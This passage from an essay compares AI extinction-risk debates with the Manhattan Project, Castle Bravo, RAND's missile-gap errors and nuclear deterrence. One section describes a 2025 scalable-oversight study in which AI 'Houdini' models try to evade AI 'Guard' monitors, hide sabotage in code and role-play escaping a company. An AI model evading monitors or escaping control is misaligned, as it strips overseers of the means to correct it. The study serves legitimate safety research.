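LA-602 doesn't support the number either. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air loses 1.6 times as much energy as it gains. Converting that factor into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and they did not give one.

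The number has also changed in the retelling. A 2025 paper on AI, discussed below, gives three in a hundred thousand, ten times the original figure. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua cites an account in The Guardian that gives one in three million, a ninth of the original. These versions differ by a factor of ninety, which suggests that no decision ever depended on the number.

Compton may have said something like this to Buck, a novelist, to explain how small the risk had to be. But there is no good evidence that anyone applied such a threshold during the war.

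### Castle Bravo

Calculations by excellent physicists can also go badly wrong. The usual example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (six million tons of TNT) and got 15. They counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed that the lithium-7 would do nothing, but it produced tritium too. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the unexpected part of the explosion was about 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people.

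Michael Nielsen, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos and knew the man who had run the measurements for the Bravo test, compares Bravo with the nitrogen calculation and is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than the nitrogen. Outstanding scientists had missed a dangerous possibility in nature, and Nielsen thinks a superintelligent AI might find such possibilities ten or a hundred times faster than people do.

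*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows how the chance of a mistake in a calculation can change the risk. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one per cent chance of disaster if it does, the possible mistake adds one in a hundred thousand. The real risk is then about eleven times the calculated one. This is another reason to distrust Compton's threshold, since no one could be sure to within three in a million that a long argument about unmeasured reactions was correct.

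But Bravo is a weaker reason to doubt LA-602 than it first appears. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so leaving out one reaction made their answer wrong. LA-602 estimated an upper limit. It assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than it probably was, so the air would not have ignited even if many of the details had been wrong.

### From Compton to the "Compton constant"

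Ord recounts the calculation in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, and dates the start of the modern age of such risks to the first nuclear test. He accepts that there was no objective risk, because the atmosphere could never have caught fire. But the physicists didn't know this for certain, so Ord argues that they took a real gamble from their own point of view. At the test, James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's leaders, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for an instant that the whole atmosphere was burning.

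Ord's distinction is also useful for AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may be expressing uncertainty about whether advanced AI is bound to be safe or bound to be deadly, without believing that the outcome is random.

In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a prominent campaigner on AI risk, called on companies to calculate the risk from advanced AI before releasing it, as Compton and his colleagues had done for the bomb. He said his own calculations gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

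The research behind this is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three of his students. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. The name comes from the Compton story, which the paper calls apocryphal.

They studied a plan for controlling AI systems that are cleverer than people. Under this plan, people use a trusted AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use the second to supervise a third, and so on. To estimate how often this would work, they had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They rated the models by the Elo system, which chess players use. If Houdini's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

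1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. A chain of supervisors works only if every link holds, so the chances are multiplied. If each of three links holds 80 per cent of the time, the chain has a 51 per cent chance of working.

Engels and his co-authors then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed against an AI whose general rating was 400 points above that of the first supervisor:

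- 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge has to decide which of two AI debaters is right
- 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game in which players look for a hidden enemy
- 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, where the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a program
- 9.4 per cent in Wargames, where an AI at a fictional company tries to escape

Tegmark's 90 per cent matches the failure rate in the last two games. The failure rate in Debate is about 48 per cent, which is hardly comforting, because a judge who tossed a coin would do nearly as well.

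The 90 per cent figure depends on how far one is willing to extrapolate from these games to superintelligence. Doing so requires the further assumptions that the gap between the supervisor and the supervised is about 400 points, that trends among the models of 2025 continue far beyond them, and that failures at different links are independent. The models were also only role-playing. In Wargames, a third AI narrated the story and decided whether the escape had succeeded, and in 12 per cent of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and they write that more realistic tests would be needed to estimate the Compton constant.

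The paper argues more convincingly that a single probability isn't enough. If people must pass the same test repeatedly, and any failure is permanent, the risk accumulates. With a 10 per cent chance of failure each year, the chance of still being in control falls below half in less than seven years. Häggström makes a similar point about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If every new model carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

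### The estimates of September 2026

In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, several well-known people in the field posted estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that there was about a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence. Nautilus reported both statements and called this an "Oppenheimer moment" for AI scientists.

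Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected older figures from other people, which are not all about the same thing:

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | human extinction from AI within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dying as a result of superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
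| Elon Musk | up to 20% | the risk from AI, with no date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |

These numbers are far larger than Compton's supposed threshold. In 1945 about 2.3 billion people were alive, so a risk of three in a million corresponded to 6,900 expected deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive today, a ten per cent risk corresponds to 820 million, more than 100,000 times as many. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic to argue for research. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety without knowing how worried he ought to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the risk by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

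Multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss can make almost any precaution look compulsory, so expected deaths can be a misleading measure. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk from a single AI model amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't think this alone proves that releasing the model would be wrong. This problem mostly disappears when the risk is 10 per cent, since people routinely act on risks of that size, which leaves the question of whether the 10 per cent is right.

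### Calculation and judgement

Teller and Bethe disagreed in 1942 about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they agreed on the physics that would settle the question. Bethe could show that particular assumptions in Teller's calculations were unjustified. Teller later co-wrote the report that ruled out the danger he had raised.

AI researchers have no such theory. Nobody can write an equation for what a superintelligent system would want, put in the most pessimistic values and show that humanity would still survive. As a result, well-informed people can study the same evidence for years without coming closer to agreement. Hinton considers the risk substantial, while Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, considers it negligible. The Economist reported that professional forecasters with good records were more optimistic than AI experts. Such a wide range suggests that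 each estimate mostly reflects the general outlook of the person who made it.

Another difference is that people's decisions don't affect whether nitrogen can sustain a fire, but the danger from AI depends on what companies and governments do, so an estimate has to include a guess about their behaviour. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. Someone who agrees with him may still think extinction unlikely, because they expect people to solve the problem or to stop in time.

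People who publish such estimates usually admit that these are judgements. Hubinger presented his as a personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he later added that the risk from current models was low. Irving wrote that he expected his estimate to stay between 10 and 90 per cent until humanity had either survived or not. In his view, then, waiting for a proper calculation would not help, because none will arrive in time. Axios explains that inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. But the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with the next generation of aircraft.

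This shorthand can mislead, because a figure like 10 per cent sounds as though someone had measured it, and comparing it with Compton's makes it sound more scientific. That makes the comparison useful to campaigners, which may be why the three-in-a-million story has outlived Bethe's denial of it. But removing the number would not make the danger any smaller. Häggström agrees that there are no reliable probabilities for AI and concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. That is close to the condition Compton described in his memoir, which put the burden of proof on the physicists to rule the disaster out. They could meet it because they had a theory of fusion and radiation. AI developers do not yet have anything comparable, so a rule like Compton's would currently forbid them to build superintelligence.

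## RAND, the missile gap and the fear of losing a race

Fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project. In the late 1950s Americans were again afraid of losing a race, this time to the Soviet Union over long-range missiles. They badly overestimated the Soviet programme, as did some of the country's cleverest strategists, at the RAND Corporation in California. RAND interests people who work on AI risk partly because it developed methods that they still use, and partly because its staff worked urgently on a danger that they had misjudged.

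### How RAND studied nuclear war

The American air force set up Project RAND in 1946 to keep civilian scientists working for it after the war. RAND became an independent non-profit organisation two years later, though the air force still paid for most of its research.

John von Neumann was a consultant at RAND. He and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had founded game theory in 1944, as the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians there, devised the game later known as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players can each cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People often describe arms races this way, including the race to build AI.

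RAND's other main method was systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of whole military plans under a range of assumptions. Albert Wohlstetter used it to study where the Air Force should base its bombers. He worked out how many would survive a surprise attack and concluded that the force was alarmingly vulnerable. Much of RAND's later work was on ways to protect it. The ideas under study in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* included missiles that moved by land or on barges, and an aircraft that could carry missiles aloft for three to five days without refuelling.

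The physicist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios, step-by-step stories of how a war might start and unfold. The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats and bargaining. Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who studied decisions under uncertainty, first came to RAND in the summer of 1958. He later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### The missile gap

The missile gap began as a mistake about bombers. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a history of nuclear strategy. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter of it. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and the next year's national estimate predicted it could have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists then worked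 out from tail numbers in photographs that the factory was building the planes in batches of five, not ten. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past the attachés twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Forecasts of a large Soviet bomber fleet disappeared, but American analysts still believed that the Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to destroy the American one. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

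Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap* (released in 2011), a formerly secret CIA history, set the official forecast of February 1960 beside the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

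The Army and Navy forecast a smaller Soviet missile force, but few people took them seriously. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force would have weakened the Air Force's case for a large American one.

Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were wrong. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, knew that a new missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. The low count could have meant that the Soviet Union was not about to deploy hundreds of missiles, but Lanphier told the head of the CIA that the agency must be missing most of the tests. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles,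 replied that the Russians were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, a belief that let them discount any failure to find missiles.

Better evidence began to arrive in August 1960, when an American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. The national estimate of June 1961 still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. On 6 September the CIA told the White House, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (1961), that this was "probably too high". Later that month a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered it to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, but its own figure was now about 50, down from the 120 or more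 that Parkinson and Potter show it had claimed in June.

Someone broke the rules to tell Ellsberg, who was working at the Pentagon, that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he could not share this with his colleagues at RAND because they would all have lost their access to secrets if the news had spread.

The first Soviet missile was enormous, and its crews could not keep it fueled for long. The Soviet leaders therefore deployed very few and waited for a better design, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet build-up came later, and by mid-1964 the country had 205 to 235 launchers, according to an estimate published by the State Department. The United States kept building missiles after the gap disappeared. TIME's *Defense 200 on Target* reported that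 it had 200 ICBMs, at least twice the estimated Soviet number, and was aiming for more than a thousand.

### Why RAND's analysis did not catch the mistake

RAND's strategists worried about a "deterrence gap", in which even a modest Soviet force might destroy the American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. They thought this argument did not depend on counting missiles. Wohlstetter made the case to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an influential article published in January 1959.

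RAND's analysts also used sensitivity analysis, changing their main assumptions to see whether their conclusions still held. They had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles, so they tried 150 and 250 and still found a serious danger. But after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to contractors such as RAND, and RAND then got its figures from the Air Force. Its analysts did not know that the Army and Navy expected only 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. Kaplan also points out that the analysts shared the Air Force's assumption that the Soviet Union would probably threaten an attack as soon as it could carry one out.

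So their method was sound, but every number they tried was too high. People who estimate the risk from AI can make the same mistake, since trying several values for a probability helps only if one of them is right. A group whose members all read the same forecasts may never consider the right value.

### Belfield's warning

In May 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used this history as a warning to effective altruists and AI researchers. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) described two "sprints", the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962. In both, talented and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had actually decided not to sprint. Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942, and the Soviet Union chose in 1958 not to build large numbers of its first missile.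 Belfield thought the Americans had mainly sped up a dangerous technology, by perhaps ten years for the bomb and five for the missiles. Einstein and Ellsberg both came to see their part in these efforts as the greatest mistake of their lives.

This account oversimplifies the history in places. The MAUD report did more than Einstein's letter to start the American bomb project, though fear of Germany also drove the British scientists behind it. The American ICBM programme began before the missile gap, which made it bigger and more urgent. Von Neumann chaired the committee that recommended speeding up the programme in 1954, and President Eisenhower gave it top priority in 1955. Belfield, following Ellsberg, also says the June 1961 estimate found only four Soviet missiles, but that estimate still allowed for up to 100.

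The essay's portrait of RAND comes from Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Ellsberg remembered colleagues who believed they were literally working to save the world and who understood the danger better than generals, Congress or even the president. He called this knowledge "an enlivening burden". In his first summer he worked seventy hours a week. The lights stayed on all night because people came and went as they liked, and at lunch they talked only about work. When he gave an opinion at an early meeting, Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted, because his friends had argued this way at university, and he felt he had found a home. He and another young analyst did not expect to live long enough to collect a pension, so neither joined RAND's generous plan.

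Belfield had heard people in effective altruism and AI safety say the same things about pensions and about being willing to work for nothing. He also recognised the blunt arguments, the sense of having an important secret insight, the high starting salaries and the shortage of women.

He feared that such people would one day become convinced of an "AGI gap", meaning that a rival was about to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) before them. They might then campaign for a national sprint of their own, most likely an American one against China. He drew three lessons:

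- Make sure that you are really in a race. Before starting a sprint, people should look for evidence that the rival has started one. Researchers might stop publishing, for example, or chips and government money might flow into a new project.
- Be careful about secrecy. It kept the missile gap alive, and having access to secrets made Ellsberg and his colleagues feel that they understood a situation they had got wrong.
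- Scientists should not give up their power easily. A sprint needs experts to call for it and then to carry it out, so they can refuse to do either.

### The objections

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections, which Belfield partly accepted. One reader pointed out that two chosen cases cannot establish a pattern. Belfield had acknowledged in the essay that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it took four, but this did not change the lessons he drew. He agreed that the essay was inadequate evidence that people usually overestimate their rivals. He had meant it as a cautionary tale that might prompt someone to ask in time whether they were repeating Ellsberg's mistake.

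Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and that a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that it was reasonable to guard against it even if it was unlikely. Belfield replied that he had already called the scientists arguably right to join, given what they knew. His point was that they carried on after learning that Germany had no bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and the American missile build-up continued after 1961. A third reader added that once people have invested heavily in a race, they find it hard to stop even when they discover that nobody is racing them.

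The third lesson puzzled a reader who thought the scientists had used their power effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield answered that they gave up that power later. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and others advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but the government overruled them and most of them went on working for the programme. Ellsberg thought the only person who left was his father, an engineer who designed factories.

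The comments also did not settle a difficulty with the first lesson. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to model teams that race to build AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. Belfield's advice can still hold, because their model assumes that everyone is racing, whereas he wanted people to find out whether the rival is racing at all. But spying to find that out could also show that the rival is close behind.

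### What AI safety inherited from RAND

The culture that Belfield describes at RAND mostly resembles that of AI safety rather than having shaped it. Young, clever people who think that a catastrophe is near, and that few others understand it, will probably work long hours and neglect their pensions whether or not they have heard of RAND. Belfield noted that the Manhattan Project had the same atmosphere. These similarities are evidence that the situations are alike, at least in how they feel to the people in them, but not that the danger is the same.

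The history of RAND's methods is easier to trace. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Mathematicians had used this idea to analyse gambling since the seventeenth century. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few simple rules must act as though maximising the expected value of some measure of satisfaction. Rationalists on LessWrong often treat this theorem as the standard of rational choice, so they inherited that standard directly from von Neumann, though not specifically from RAND.

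*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five other historians, argues that Cold War thinkers at RAND and similar places replaced an older idea of reason, which depended on judgement, with rules so exact that a machine could apply them. Elizabeth Popp Berman's *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) traces how RAND's analysts took their methods to the Pentagon in 1961, and how those methods then spread through the American government and schools of public policy. Effective altruists do something similar when they compare charities by the good done per dollar, but they learned it mainly from health economics and moral philosophy, and any influence from RAND was indirect.

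RAND also produced a famous objection to this way of thinking. In 1961 Ellsberg showed that many sensible people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This preference violates expected-value reasoning, which treats an unknown probability the same as a known one. The same problem arises when someone multiplies a rough guess at the probability of extinction by billions of lives.

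Kahn made scenarios popular, and planners at the oil company Shell took them up in the 1970s. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It describes, month by month, how AI might surpass people, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved. RAND staff had run similar games about international crises in the 1950s, but by 2025 such methods were so common in business and government that using them does not show a direct debt to Kahn. In the story, China steals an advanced American model and stays a few months behind. In one of the two endings, the leading American company presses on for fear of losing its lead, and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. *AI 2027* warns against racing, but its plot still depends on a guess about how fast China is moving.

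People worried about AI created the clearest institutional link when they went to RAND and paid for research there. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk, became head of RAND in 2022. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than 15 million dollars that year. Earlier, in September 2018, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation, interviewed Ellsberg, RAND's best-known critic, who had published *The Doomsday Machine* the year before.

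### Herman Kahn and his critics

Kahn became the public face of RAND's way of thinking with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). One of its tables lists "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", ranging from 2 million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn thought that most survivors and their descendants could still live normal and happy lives. James Newman, who reviewed the book for *Scientific American*, wondered whether Kahn really existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder".

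Late in 2026 an essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams made the same charge against the people who run AI companies. It called them "the Herman Kahns of our time" and asked Newman's question about Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. It complained that a small group of experts was calmly gambling with everybody's lives, this time for enormous profit. It quoted Altman's remark from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

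Kahn offered to answer Newman in *Scientific American*, but the editor was not interested, so Kahn wrote another book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He compared nuclear war with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which had lasted partly because respectable people would not discuss it. When critics complained of RAND's icy rationality, he wanted to ask whether they would prefer a warm, human error. He also insisted that the number of deaths mattered. A war that killed 20 million people would be a horror, he argued, but preparations that kept it from killing 100 million would save 80 million lives.

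Kahn's critics reasonably objected that leaders may take more risks if they believe their country can survive a nuclear war, so a calculation meant to save lives could help to start one. Kahn was also too confident about recovery. He did not know that smoke from burning cities might cool the climate, an effect called nuclear winter that scientists first described in the 1980s.

Kahn's defence still works for AI safety researchers who publish probabilities of extinction or describe how AI might kill everyone. They are studying a disaster in the hope of preventing it, and their critics would not be any safer if they stopped. It works less well for heads of AI companies such as Altman, Amodei and Musk, because Kahn did not build bombs and their companies build the systems they have warned about. They need a further argument, usually that someone less careful will build the technology if they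 do not, which depends on there being a race.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about superintelligence. He predicted that the American government would take control of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028, in a programme he called "The Project". He thought companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment. His call for a national sprint against China, coming from someone in AI safety, was close to what Belfield had feared two years earlier.

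The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its own recommendation that November, and Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" followed in February 2025. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Wright's department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposed that the Army support such a project as it supported the original in the war, when it built and guarded the secret cities.

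The largest programme to use the name so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Critics thought the comparison was misleading. A commentator in the South China Morning Post wrote that the American government had owned the wartime project but would now be a tenant of technology companies. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* noted that the Manhattan Project built a bomb during a war Congress had declared, and objected to using wartime language to discourage questions about public money going to private partners. China-US Focus argued that a secret weapons project was a poor model for open scientific work.

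In 2026 the government still left the most advanced systems to private companies. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves, the Associated Press reported. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was a government programme run by General Leslie Groves. Officials seem to use the project's name mainly to convey urgency and the will to win, which fits the explanation that people compare AI with the bomb because the comparison is useful.

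### Is China racing?

The journalist Garrison Lovely raised an objection much like Belfield's to the commission's recommendation. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), a post that cites Belfield's essay, Lovely argued that the commission had given little evidence that China was making an all-out effort to reach general intelligence.

People who think China is racing can point to its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his goal is general intelligence, and Chinese firms make many of the best open models. The evidence about the Chinese government is less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and their budgets are smaller than those of American companies. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese companies, promised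 in February 2025 to spend about 53 billion dollars over three years.

China's progress in AI is easier to judge than the number of Soviet missiles was, because anyone can download and test its open models. A secret state project would be harder to see, and people who suspect one can always say China is hiding it, much as Strategic Air Command said about the monasteries. But doubts about China's intentions do not prove that those intentions are harmless. The Soviet Union had four launchers in 1961 and more than 200 three years later. A country that is not sprinting today may start, especially if it sees its rival sprint. Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI, which might at least give each a better idea of what the other is doing.

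Belfield defined a sprint by its cost. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its most expensive year, a share equal to about 84 billion dollars in 2022. According to a count by Tom's Hardware in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion on capital investment that year, more than eight times as much. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the companies' money is divided among competitors and pays for data centres that also run ordinary online services. It is also private money, which investors expect to get back. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, called it a major difference from the 1940s that the main actors, inventions and investment are all in the private sector.

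This limits what Belfield's first lesson can achieve. He imagined scientists who were wrong about a foreign rival persuading a government to sprint. The American companies sprinted without waiting for the government, and their closest rivals are each other. They can see from product launches and published accounts that these rivals are real, so a better intelligence estimate of China would not stop them.

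They might still be wrong about what winning is worth. On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Szilárd, distinguishes people racing from a situation that rewards whoever goes fastest. She compares AI companies to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Hurrying makes sense if the horses are full of treasure, but if they are full of enemy soldiers, the first city to bring one in is the first to fall. In her view, the fact that everyone else is hurrying doesn't justify endangering other people.

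In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, argues that people who dismiss the danger of AI have little reason to race. If AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or the car, a country that falls behind can copy it and catch up. A small lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast and gave its owner overwhelming power, and then it would matter even more whether the owner could control it. Aschenbrenner accepts that danger and wants a lead to allow time to deal with it. His plan works only if the leader then slows down, but the United States kept building missiles after it learned it was ahead.

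## Nuclear deterrence and its adaptation to superintelligence

A country that fears a rival will build superintelligence first can speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner wanted, or stop its rival's. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected powerful states to turn to sabotage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Both are forms of deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. Strategists spent much of the 1950s and 1960s working out when such threats succeed, and critics of MAIM rely heavily on those strategists' findings.

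### Why weapons have to survive an attack

In the late 1950s most Western writers thought that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible. Oppenheimer had compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. In the RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) objected that deterrence is not automatic. A country's weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it to strike back. One old atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so having as many weapons as the enemy does little to show that a country can deter an attack.

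The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and America had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

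Surviving an attack is also just one of six hurdles a retaliatory force must clear. The force has to run safely and affordably for years in peacetime. After an attack, enough of it must survive, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. If a weapon had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about one in six would succeed. The attacker can study all the hurdles and strike when the defender is weakest.

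Wohlstetter complained that Western experts planned for convenient enemies, who would fly in over the Arctic and give plenty of warning. The public record showed that the average American bomber spent about four per cent of its time in the air, sometimes without bombs, but many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any time.

Albert Wohlstetter was wrong about how soon the Soviet Union could launch a crushing surprise attack, for the same reasons that everyone at RAND was wrong about Soviet missiles. His distinction between striking first and striking second has held up much better because it doesn't depend on any particular forecast. It also implies, oddly, that each side is safer when the other side's weapons can also survive an attack, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them at the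 first alarm.

### Mutual assured destruction

During the 1960s the United States put many of its missiles in submarines and underground silos. In a statement printed by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, claimed that the country could absorb a surprise attack and still launch a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system".

The Pentagon also considered protecting the population. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year comparing missile defences, warning systems, fallout shelters and other ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. His memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* explains that the study concluded the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack that cost less than the defence. American policy then shifted from limiting the damage to making sure the country could retaliate.

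Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, neither could win by attacking. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, which classifies each period by the two sides' capabilities, dates this condition from 1968. Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, named it "mutual assured destruction", or MAD. It depended on protecting weapons from attack while leaving cities exposed, so a good missile defence could upset it by letting one side hope to survive a war.

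*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about the race to build AI, includes a short formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attempt. Attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is zero. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy would need a prize worth at least 111. At 50 per cent, the prize must be worth 1,000. At 1 per cent, when retaliation is nearly certain, it must be worth 99,000, which is more than any realistic prize.

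### Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

The formula describes one government's choice, but each side also has to guess what the other will do. The two tables below list A's result first and B's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

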